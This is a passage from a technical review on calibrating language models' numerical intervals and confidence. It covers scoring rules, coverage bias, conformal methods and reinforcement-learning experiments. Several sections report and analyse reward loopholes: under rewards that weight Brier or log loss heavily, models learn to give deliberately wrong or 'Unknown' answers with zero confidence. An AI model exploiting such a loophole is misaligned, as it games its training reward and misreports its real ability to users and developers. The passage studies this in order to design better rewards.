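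Those figures are much lower than the coverage on QuantSightBench, which may be partly due to how the prompts were worded. One prompt asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with a "95% confidence interval". In survey research, that phrase usually describes the uncertainty from questioning only a sample of people. A model that interpreted it that way would give a narrow interval that doesn't include its own uncertainty about the survey's results.

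Systematic mistakes in the estimates also lowered coverage. On questions about American health, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. More reasoning is not a reliable remedy, because it would help only if it corrected this tendency to guess low. On QuantSightBench, more reasoning effort clearly improved coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.1.

Reasoning might even make intervals too narrow. Epstein and colleagues describe a "tunnel vision effect", in which a model becomes more certain after following its own line of argument. Suppose half of a model's possible lines of reasoning lead to an answer of about 10^13 and the other half to about 10^15. Together they imply a wide interval, but after following one of them the model may give a narrow interval around that answer. Epstein and colleagues defined a measure of this effect but reported no measurements.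 The wider intervals that Hobor and colleagues found at higher effort suggest that more reasoning doesn't always narrow a model's intervals.

Asking for several answers at once is another way to bring up alternatives. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates of a probability, each with a weight. In one example, Jhang asked a model how likely a keen birdwatcher was to drive a truck for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. Asked for one estimate, the model answered 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

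Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests. Only one confirmed effect was larger than the minimum size set in advance as important, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by two to four percentage points. Using the weights in the average hardly changed the result, so most of the increase came from the request itself. These experiments tested single probabilities rather than intervals, but they give little reason to expect that listing alternatives will automatically improve a model's judgments.

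At least one model responds to a complete lack of information. When Zou and Liu replaced the names of the characteristics with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 always gave an estimate of zero with a standard deviation of 1, a conventional way of expressing no opinion. With the real names, the two models' stated uncertainty was unreliable, and coverage ranged from 10% to 100%. This fits the idea that models can detect when they clearly lack information but misjudge how far off their estimates can be when they have only some. No one has tested whether a list of specific reasons for error would help.

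The idea that people stay too close to a best guess is also untested for models' intervals. Hobor and colleagues always asked for a best estimate along with the bounds, while FermiEval asked only for the bounds, but the two studies also used different questions and mostly different models. A fair test would use both formats on the same questions and ask for the lower and upper bounds in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other.

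## What proper scoring rules guarantee in theory

A model rewarded only for the coverage of its 90% intervals could earn the full reward without learning to give good ones. Dorst notes that a forecaster who knows nothing could do this by making nine of every ten intervals infinitely wide and the tenth so absurd that it misses.

Statistical methods can behave a little like this even when no one is trying to cheat. *TabReliBench* (2026), a test of models that make predictions from tables of data, reports that some methods for correcting intervals return infinite ones. Others can shrink an interval until its lower bound passes its upper bound, leaving it empty.

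A reward could also depend on width, but it isn't obvious how much to reward narrowness. One option is to score each interval by its width plus a fixed penalty if it misses, with lower scores being better. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of 9.7 gives her best interval 90% coverage. But with the same penalty, her best interval has only 75% coverage if her standard deviation is 2, and if it is 4, she does best to give a single number and accept the penalty. Each extra unit of width adds the same amount to the score but covers less probability when she knows less, so a fixed penalty makes the least informed forecasters give the narrowest intervals.

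### The best bounds under the interval score

The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with the size of the miss, by 2/α points per unit. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit adds 20 points.

If a forecaster raises her upper bound by one small unit, the interval becomes one unit wider, which always adds one point to her penalty. If the truth is above the bound, the miss also shrinks by one unit, which subtracts 2/α points. The expected reduction is therefore 2/α times the probability that the truth is above the bound.

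Suppose the multiplier is 20 and a forecaster sees a 12% chance that the true value lies above her upper bound. Raising the bound by one point adds 1 point to her width penalty but reduces her expected penalty for missing by 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 points, so she should raise it. If she sees only a 2% chance, the expected reduction is 0.4 points, so she should lower the bound. The two effects balance when the chance is α/2, or 5%. The same argument applies to the lower bound, so her best interval runs from her 5% quantile to her 95% quantile.

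This argument doesn't depend on the shape of her beliefs. It also applies to each question separately, so nine infinite intervals and one absurd interval would get a terrible score.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that the interval score is essentially the only suitable score that treats misses above and below the interval alike and doesn't change when the bounds and the truth all shift by the same amount. Dropping the second property allows other scores. For example, Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms before scoring, which still makes the 5% and 95% quantiles the best bounds.

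Under a proper scoring rule, a person expects the best score from reporting the quantiles of her own beliefs, which may be too certain. In training, developers average a model's score over real outcomes. That average is best when the model reports the true quantiles given the information in each question, so training could in principle correct the model's overconfidence. But this assumes that the model can represent those quantiles, that it has enough data to learn them, and that later questions resemble the training questions.

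### How little a narrow interval costs

The interval score is best at the right width, but it gets worse only slowly as the width moves away from it. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and she places her bounds at a distance *h* on either side of the centre. Her expected score is

2*h* + 40 × (φ(*h*) − *h* × *q*),

where φ(*h*) is the height of the bell curve at *h* and *q* is the chance that the truth is above the upper bound.

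| Half-width *h* | Coverage | Expected score (lower is better) | Excess over the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68% | 5.33 | 29% |
| 1.30 | 81% | 4.42 | 7% |
| 1.50 | 87% | 4.17 | 1% |
| 1.645 | 90% | 4.13 | 0% |
| 2.00 | 95% | 4.34 | 5% |
| 2.50 | 99% | 5.08 | 23% |

Near the best width, widening the interval increases the penalty for width by almost as much as it reduces the expected penalty for misses, so small errors hardly change the score. Narrowing the interval by about a fifth lowers coverage by nine percentage points but worsens the score by only 7%. Large errors worsen the score more when the interval is too narrow than when it is too wide. A half-width 0.645 below the best one worsens the score by 29%, and one 0.645 above it worsens the score by 15%. A forecaster who is unsure of the best width should therefore make her interval somewhat wider.

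A small gain in accuracy can hide overprecision. The best expected interval score is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecaster's errors. If one forecaster's errors are 7% smaller than another's, her 90% intervals can have only 81% coverage and still tie with those of a rival whose coverage is exactly 90%. A ranking by interval score therefore doesn't show which forecaster is better calibrated.

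Detecting the difference also takes many questions. If two forecasters answer the same questions with half-widths of 1.30 and 1.645, it takes about 230 questions, on average, for the gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error. By the same standard, about 70 questions would be enough to show that the first forecaster's coverage is below 90%. Developers therefore have good reason to check coverage during training, even though they shouldn't reward it.

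### Asking for the shortest interval

People who ask for a 90% interval often want the shortest range that is 90% likely to contain the answer. If the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric with a single peak, this range is the same as the central interval. If her beliefs are lopsided, reporting the shortest range instead of the central interval can worsen her interval score.

Suppose she is predicting a waiting time that averages ten minutes, and her beliefs follow an exponential distribution, in which shorter waits are always more likely than longer ones. Her central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 minutes, but the range from 0 to 23 minutes also has a 90% chance of containing the answer. The shorter range has a worse expected interval score, 43.0 compared with 39.7 for the central one. A model trained on this score would learn to give the central interval even when told to give the shortest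 90% range.

Switching to another scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for many realistic sets of possible beliefs, no scoring rule always makes the true shortest interval the best answer. One of their examples, from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, shows why.

Suppose a forecaster spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Her shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. If she instead spread the 90% evenly between 0 and 2, her shortest 90% interval would be 0 to 2. If she combines these two sets of beliefs, giving the first a weight of 99% and the second a weight of 1%, the range from 0 to 1 contains only 89.55% of the probability, and her shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

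Any positive weight on the second set of beliefs doubles the length of the shortest interval. But an expected score is an average, so it changes smoothly with the weights. If "0 to 1" scores strictly better than "0 to 2" under the first set of beliefs, it still does when the second set has a small enough weight, even though "0 to 2" is then the correct interval.

The same problem arises when people are asked for any interval with exactly 90% probability. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score for shortest intervals exists when beliefs are mixtures of bell curves. In practice, it is simpler to ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles and use the interval score.

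Even then, questions with whole-number answers can have several equally good intervals. Suppose the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and the nominal level is 80%. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. Coverage above the nominal level therefore does not always indicate underconfidence.

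### Fitting bounds to limited data

A model trained on a proper score can give intervals that are too narrow simply because it had too few training examples. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for quantile regression, which fits a formula for a quantile by minimizing pinball loss on those examples.

Their theorem covers a case that should be easy. The outcome is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise, and the fitted formula has the same form, so it could match the true quantile exactly. The inputs follow independent bell curves, and the noise can have almost any smooth distribution. A developer uses *n* examples to fit the quantile at a level τ above one half. When *d* and *n* are both large and *d*/*n* is small, the share of new outcomes at or below the fitted quantile is approximately

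τ − (τ − ½) × *d*/*n*.

With ten examples for each input, only about 86% of new outcomes fall below a fitted 90% quantile. The result is symmetric for low quantiles. If the formula holds for both bounds of a 90% interval, each bound leaves out 9.5% of outcomes instead of 5%, and the interval covers only 81%.

The main cause is error in the estimated weights, which makes the fitted bound too high for some inputs and too low for others. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and 90% of outcomes should fall below the bound. If the bound is half a standard deviation too low, 78% fall below it, and if it is half a standard deviation too high, 96% do. The average is 87% rather than 90%. Soll and Klayman's example of random errors in people's intervals works the same way.

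Older guarantees of correct coverage assume that the number of examples grows while the number of inputs stays fixed. Bai and colleagues show that when there are many more inputs than examples, training in a version of their linear setting can produce a bound that passes exactly through every training outcome. About 50% of new outcomes then fall below the bound, even if the developer asked for the 90% or 99% quantile.

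They also trained linear models and small neural networks to predict 90% quantiles on real data. These are their results for four of the six datasets:

| Data | Training examples | Linear model | Network with 64 units per layer | Network with 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in communities | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| Bicycle rentals | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
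| School achievement | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| Medical survey, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

The larger networks had lower coverage, although all the models minimized the same proper score. When Bai and colleagues trained only the last layer of the large network, coverage was between 88% and 90% on all six datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks or language models, but these results suggest that flexible models can have a much worse version of the same problem.

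Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) simulated a linear model with 90 inputs and 300 examples in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*. Outcomes exceeded the fitted 90% quantile more than 20% of the time, instead of 10%. This agrees with the formula from Bai and colleagues, which predicts 22%.

One correction is to fit a more extreme quantile than the one required. With ten examples per input, the formula implies that 90% of new outcomes would fall below a fitted 94.4% quantile. Gibbs and colleagues choose the adjustment by checking each example against a fit that excludes it. In their simulations, this worked with at least ten examples per input. With fewer, even the most extreme quantile was too low, so they also had to penalize large weights, which makes the fitted formula less sensitive to individual examples.

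### A low score without calibration

Even unlimited data doesn't guarantee calibration if the model can't represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes. Each case has one measurement, spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the half that are "no" and between −1 and 3 for the half that are "yes". The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

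Logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve, can't represent those two sudden steps. The best curve gives a probability of 75% to some cases that are "yes" only half the time, and 85% to others that are always "yes". Logistic regression could instead answer 50% every time, which would be perfectly calibrated. But log loss, a proper score equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, averages about 0.42 for the curve, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50% and 0.35 for the true probabilities. Minimizing the loss makes calibration worse in this case, because separating "yes" cases from "no" cases lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it.

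Błasiok and colleagues also show when a low loss does imply calibration. If events given a probability of 75% happen half the time, replacing every "75%" with "50%" lowers the loss. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such relabelling can lower the loss. They also show that if no smooth relabelling can lower the loss by much, the calibration error must be small.

They suggest that this is why some large neural networks are well calibrated. A network with enough layers can learn the relabelling itself, so training should already have made any easy improvement. But the improvement has to carry over to new cases, and results from Bai and colleagues suggest that networks that memorize a small training set can have a very low training loss and still be poorly calibrated.

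Developers can run a similar check on intervals for questions held back from training by multiplying all the widths by the same factor. If a factor above 1 clearly improves the interval score, the intervals were too narrow. But the check isn't very sensitive: when outcomes follow a bell curve, rescaling intervals with 87% coverage could improve the score by only about 1%.

Proper scores have a different weakness when a model chooses the event it is scored on. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider models that answer a question and state the probability that their answer is right. A model that is 70% sure of its answer and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%, it gets a perfect score of 0.

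One solution is to give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. A model with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If the Brier score counts double, the loophole returns for hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 for its best answer, but 0 for a deliberate mistake given with 0% confidence. Interval questions don't have this loophole, because the model can't change the number it has to predict.

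### New kinds of question

A model can have good coverage overall and poor coverage on some types of question. Suppose 80% of the training questions are easy and 20% are hard. If a model's 90% intervals contain the answer for 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, its overall coverage is 90%. If users then ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, coverage falls to 82.5%, although the model hasn't changed.

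Training on the interval score pushes the model to correct both groups, because the best bounds for each question are its own 5% and 95% quantiles. This applies only to the kinds of question that appear in training, so a low score on populations and temperatures doesn't guarantee good intervals for company finances.

Conformal adjustment, which widens or narrows a model's intervals after training, offers a firmer guarantee of overall coverage. In the version that Epstein and colleagues describe, researchers take a set of questions the model hasn't trained on and measure how far each answer lies outside the model's interval, using negative numbers for answers inside it. They rank these distances, choose one near the top, and move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that amount. If the chosen distance is negative, the bounds move inwards.

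With 99 such questions and a nominal level of 90%, they would choose the 90th smallest distance. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen one. This holds however bad the original intervals were. But a 90% interval requires at least nine held-out questions. With fewer, the method has to return an infinite interval.

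The guarantee depends on the new question coming from the same source, and it applies only to coverage averaged over all questions. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, describe networks used in particle physics that have the right overall coverage but miss far too often in some regions of the data. Researchers can calculate a separate adjustment for each region, but the regions with the worst coverage often have the fewest examples, which makes their adjustments unreliable.

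No method can guarantee useful intervals for every individual question without making assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this for inputs that vary continuously. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each possible input, whatever the data are like, must return a range of infinite total length at least 90% of the time, which is no more informative than Dorst's nine infinite intervals.

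### Scoring a handful of sampled answers

Developers can also train a model on the spread of its repeated answers instead of on bounds that it states. A common score for this is the CRPS. For *K* sampled answers *x*₁ to *x*_K and a true value *y*, a standard way to calculate it is

(1/*K*) × Σ|*x*ₖ − *y*| − (1/(2*K*²)) × ΣΣ|*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|.

The first part is the average error, and the second part rewards spread-out answers. Lower scores are better. If a model answers 3, 4 and 8 and the truth is 5, the average error is 2. The differences between all nine ordered pairs of answers add up to 20, so the second part is 20/18 = 1.11 and the score is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89.

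This calculation gives too little credit for spread because three of the nine pairs compare an answer with itself, so their difference is always zero. With *K* answers, *K* of the *K*² pairs are self-comparisons, which makes the average difference 1 − 1/*K* times the average over pairs of separate answers.

The effect on the best forecast is easy to calculate for bell curves. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's answers have the right centre and a standard deviation of *s*. Apart from a constant factor, the expected score is

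√(1 + *s*²) − *c* × *s*/√2, where *c* = 1 − 1/*K*.

It is lowest when *s* = *c*/√(2 − *c*²). If *c* were 1, the best *s* would also be 1, which is the true spread. For finite numbers of answers, the best spread is too small:

| Sampled answers *K* | Best spread, as a share of the true spread | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 84% |
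| 32 | 0.94 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 89% |

With one answer, the score is the absolute error, so the model does best by always giving the same number. With 12 answers, the reward for spread is 8% too small, but the spread that scores best is 15% too small. The CRPS, like the interval score, is nearly flat around its best value, so a small bias in the reward can change the best-scoring forecast a lot.

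Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, base a training reward on this formula with 12 answers. They acknowledge the bias and say that the score's guarantee of honesty doesn't carry over to small samples. They describe the effect on spread as slight, but losing six percentage points of coverage would matter.

Dividing the second part by 2*K*(*K* − 1) instead of 2*K*² corrects the bias, because it leaves the pairs that compare an answer with itself out of the average. The expected score is then the true CRPS for any *K* of at least 2. In the example with three answers, the second part becomes 20/12 = 1.67 and the score falls to 0.33. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) uses this version, which it credits to Zamo and Naveau, and warns that the uncorrected score favours models with too little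 spread. The bias can therefore affect both training and comparisons between finished models.

If all but one of the answers exactly match the truth, the corrected score is zero whatever the last answer is, so it does not penalize an absurd one. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a weather model trained on this kind of score, avoids the problem by mixing the corrected and uncorrected versions. A later paper on the same model, *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), gives the corrected version a weight of 95%. For bell curves and 12 answers, the best forecast under that mixture would have 89.7% coverage.

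Yan and colleagues estimate the CRPS from token probabilities instead of comparing sampled answers. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so they calculate the Brier score at a few randomly chosen thresholds. Weighting each score to account for how likely its threshold was to be chosen gives an unbiased estimate of the full CRPS.

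## Experiments that train or recalibrate models' intervals

### Rewarding a set of sampled predictions

Park and colleagues tested the CRPS as a training reward for small language models that predict numbers, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. They calculated the reward from the spread of a model's repeated answers, so the model never had to state an interval.

For each training question, the model gives 12 answers, and the CRPS scores them as a set. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares these answers with one another and makes the better ones more probable. GRPO needs a separate reward for each answer, so Park and colleagues reward each one by how much worse the set's score would be without it.

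In their example, the true value is 5 and a model answers 3, 4 and 8, which gives a CRPS of 0.89.

| Answer | Squared error | CRPS of the other two answers | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

A reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last. Under the CRPS, the 8 gets as much credit as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value. The 3 gets less because the 4 is also below the true value and closer to it. GRPO compares each credit with the average, which is 0.28 here, so it would make 4 and 8 more probable and 3 less probable.

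A squared-error reward leads to very narrow sets of answers, because a model that is unsure of a number minimises its expected squared error by giving its average estimate every time. The CRPS reward counteracts this, although a score calculated from only 12 answers still slightly favours sets that are too narrow.

#### Accuracy and coverage after training

Park and colleagues compared their reward with a squared-error reward and with supervised fine-tuning on the correct numbers. The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. On two datasets, models estimated the running time or memory use of computer programs, and on three they estimated properties of molecules.

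The CRPS reward gave the most accurate predictions on all five datasets. On FreeSolv, which covers the energy released when molecules dissolve, its typical error was 2.36 kilocalories per mole, compared with 2.56 for the squared-error reward and 2.76 for fine-tuning.

The CRPS reward also appeared to give much better intervals. The coverage of 90% intervals was off by 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 with fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so errors of 15 and 42 points mean that those intervals were too narrow.

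But Park and colleagues calculated all three figures after recalibrating the variance of each model's predictions, so the figures don't show what training achieves alone. They do suggest that the squared-error reward destroyed information that recalibration couldn't restore. On the memory dataset, the model trained with that reward gave answers to the same question that typically differed by a few thousandths of a byte. Multiplying that spread by any reasonable factor would still leave it far too small.

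#### The spread before recalibration

Park and colleagues don't give coverage before recalibration, but they do report the standard deviation of the models' raw answers. If those answers were calibrated, their standard deviation would be about as large as the typical error of their average. On the molecule datasets it was much smaller:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward |
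|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 19% | 18% | 29% |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving) | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Lipophilicity (preference for oil over water) | 27% | 7% | 16% |

These percentages are the standard deviation of the answers divided by the root-mean-square error. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals built from the CRPS-trained model's raw answers would contain the true value 37%, 17% and 21% of the time. These estimates are rough because a few very large errors can raise the root-mean-square error a lot. Even so, the spread of the answers seems to have been several times too small.

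The CRPS reward produced more varied answers than the squared-error reward on all five datasets. But compared with fine-tuning, it clearly increased the spread on ESOL, left it about the same on FreeSolv and reduced it on the other three. On the dataset of running times, fine-tuning gave a standard deviation of 0.014 milliseconds and an average error of 0.013, close to the ratio expected for a calibrated bell curve. The CRPS reward cut the standard deviation to 0.005 but the average error only to 0.011.

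The CRPS on new questions was therefore 10% worse than after fine-tuning on that dataset. Park and colleagues say the narrower spread made the model more vulnerable to a few difficult cases, and that the model did slightly better than fine-tuning when they left out the worst 2%. They regard this as peculiar to one dataset. But a 90% interval has to allow for the largest errors, so leaving them out removes much of what the score is meant to measure.

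On the other four datasets, the CRPS reward improved CRPS by 1% to 9% over fine-tuning. Some of this improvement came from more accurate predictions. On FreeSolv, the typical error fell by 14% and CRPS by 9%, while the spread hardly changed. ESOL is better evidence that the reward improved the spread itself, because CRPS improved by 9% while the typical error fell by only 1%.

Using only 12 answers would make the spreads about 15% too small, which isn't enough to explain how narrow they are. Differences between the training and test questions may matter more. In the molecule datasets, the training and test molecules have different core structures, so a model could learn a spread that suits its small errors on familiar structures and then make larger errors on new ones.

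Park and colleagues turned off written reasoning in their main experiments. In a separate comparison on ESOL, a model trained to reason before answering did worse, with a typical error of 1.01, compared with 0.73 without reasoning. The reasoning model's answers also varied less. This comparison used one small model on one task, so it is weak evidence about the large reasoning models that people use for forecasting.

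### Training a model to predict quantiles

Another approach is to give a language model a value head, a small extra component that outputs numbers directly instead of writing digits. Developers can train the head with pinball loss to predict particular quantiles of a price, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles. Vedula and colleagues applied quantile regression to prices in their 2025 paper *Quantile regression with large language models for price prediction*.

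Park and colleagues compared their method with a value head trained with pinball loss, which was less accurate on all five datasets. On FreeSolv, its typical error was 2.97, compared with 2.36 for their method. However, the two methods differed in how the model produced numbers as well as in the training score. A value head trained on squared error had an even larger error on FreeSolv, 3.46, so the pinball loss may not have caused the lower accuracy.

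They compared these methods only on accuracy, so their results don't show whether pinball loss gives better intervals than the CRPS reward. A value head has the practical advantage of giving both bounds at once, whereas Park and colleagues had to sample 32 answers from their trained model for each test question.

### Rewarding honest confidence in single answers

Researchers have done more work on training models to say how likely a single answer is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question, discuss what might be wrong with its answer and then state its confidence. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

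The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia:

| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
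|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Reward for correct answers, minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. Training on the proper score almost eliminated this error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions it roughly halved the error, to 21 points, which is still large.

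A separate model that learned to predict which finished answers were right did nearly as well, without changing how the first model answered. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training the answering model, though using two large models takes more computation.

The Brier score reward improved calibration more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with this reward to skip the discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points. Adding the discussion to the model trained only on correctness reduced its error from 37 to 34 points.

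They repeated the experiment with two other models. OLMo-2 improved about as much as Qwen2.5-7B, with an error of 9 points on HotpotQA instead of 38. The newer Qwen3-8B's error fell less, from 36 to 23 points, so training on a proper score can leave much of the error in place even on familiar questions.

An average over several tests can also hide that a model looked well calibrated on one of them only by accident. On one set of common-sense questions, all the methods produced correct answers about 90% of the time. The model trained only on correctness almost always gave a confidence of 85% to 100%, so it looked well calibrated there, although its confidence was just as high on much harder questions.

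In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained several models to give a probability for each option listed in a question, without writing an answer. They trained the models on 12,800 questions using the sum of two proper scores, the Brier score and log loss. They then tested them on about 10,000 questions, more than three-quarters of which were harder versions of the training tasks or came from new sources.

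The models' average calibration error ranged from 7 to 14 points. One of the least accurate models, which was right 58% of the time, had the smallest error, while a model that was right 74% of the time had an error of 11 points. Another model processes a question repeatedly before giving its probabilities. Its accuracy rose from 70.4% after three rounds to 72.0% after eight, but its calibration error also rose slightly, because its confidence kept growing after most of its answers had stopped changing.

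A developer could adapt this approach to numerical questions by using ranges of values as the options, like the bins in Haran's experiments, but would have to choose the ranges in advance.

#### When a wrong answer earns a better score

Combining a reward for correct answers with a proper score can fail if the score's penalties are unlimited, as they are with log loss. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence. Its expected score is half a point for correctness minus a log loss of 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is better than trying to answer correctly and reporting its true confidence whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

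Damani and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the log loss, the model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time.

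The log loss did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score. A reward can therefore favour deliberate mistakes without a model learning to make them during training.

In a July 2026 comparison of reward functions, Tan and colleagues found the problem on ordinary questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing and sorted the results by difficulty:

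| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on medium questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers, minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers, minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correct answers, minus about a fifth of the log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

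The rewards that favour deliberate mistakes caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on hard questions. The theory predicts this, because an honest attempt has the lowest expected reward when it is likely to fail. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Reducing the weight of the log loss to about a fifth made such answers worthwhile only when an honest attempt had less than roughly a 0.5% chance of being right, and accuracy recovered.

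It still seems hard to predict whether a model will find the loophole. With the Brier score doubled, the same model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. On another set, BigMath, its accuracy barely changed, even on hard problems that it got right only about a third of the time.

Tan and colleagues also designed proper scores that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. A model does best on any of these scores by reporting its confidence honestly, so in theory the difference shouldn't matter once training is complete. In practice, scores that penalized overconfidence less tended to produce more confident models.

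#### Several answers with a confidence for each

Puri and colleagues extended the reward to several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, their model might list tuberculosis with 40% confidence, pneumonia with 30% and bronchitis with 30%. The reward adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts the average Brier score of the confidences. For questions with only one correct answer, the training encourages confidences that add up to no more than 100%, so the list works like a simple probability distribution.

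They compared the new model with one trained to give a single answer and a confidence, which they asked each question three times. On medical questions, the new model scored 0.77 for finding correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model, and used less than half as much text. However, its top answer was correct less often (43% compared with 55%). On the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the new model scored 0.27 compared with 0.22, and its top answer was correct slightly more often (19% compared with 17%).

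Puri and colleagues report more varied answers and better calibration for whole sets of answers. Giving a set of answers is closer to giving an interval than stating a single confidence is, because the model has to divide its probability among several possibilities. But if the true value is 100, the Brier score treats estimates of 101 and 10,000 as equally wrong, whereas the CRPS and the interval score take the distance into account.

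### Using the interval score as a reward

Qin and Andriushchenko proposed training models on the interval score. The experiments on sampled predictions and single answers suggest which parts of that training would be easy and which would need care.

A reward based on the interval score wouldn't need the 12-answer sets that Park and colleagues used, because a stated interval is already a complete forecast. Developers could score each interval separately, without the bias that comes from estimating a distribution from a few answers. They also wouldn't need to add a point for correctness, because the interval score already rewards accuracy and a model couldn't gain by making deliberate mistakes.

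The score's unlimited penalties could still cause trouble, because a single units error can outweigh dozens of ordinary questions. Capping the penalty would limit the effect of such errors, but a very uncertain model could then do best by giving an extremely narrow interval and incurring the maximum penalty, as it could with a fixed penalty for each miss.

#### A step in training that would narrow intervals

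GRPO poses a more serious problem. Its usual form divides the differences between the rewards for one question by their standard deviation, so every question has a similar influence on the model. This would push the model toward intervals that are much too narrow.

Suppose a model gives several 90% intervals for the same question, with the same centre but slightly different widths. If the truth lies inside all of them, each extra unit of width adds one point to the penalty. If the truth lies outside all of them, an extra unit still adds that point, but it also moves the nearer bound half a unit closer to the truth, which subtracts 10 points, so the penalty falls by nine. These effects balance when the intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9.

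Dividing by the standard deviation gives the one-point loss and the nine-point gain equal weight. They then balance when hits and misses are equally common, so training would push 90% intervals towards 50% coverage. The score would still be proper, but training would no longer optimize it.

Damani and colleagues left out this division, partly because they thought this might help the model learn from cases where its confidence was badly wrong. Tan and colleagues also left it out. Park and colleagues kept it, which may be one reason their models' raw answers were so close together. The credits within a set differ more when the true value is far from most of the model's answers than when it is near the middle of them. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives too little weight to the surprising values that should teach a model to spread its answers out. Training the same model with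 and without the division would show how much it matters.

#### What else might carry over

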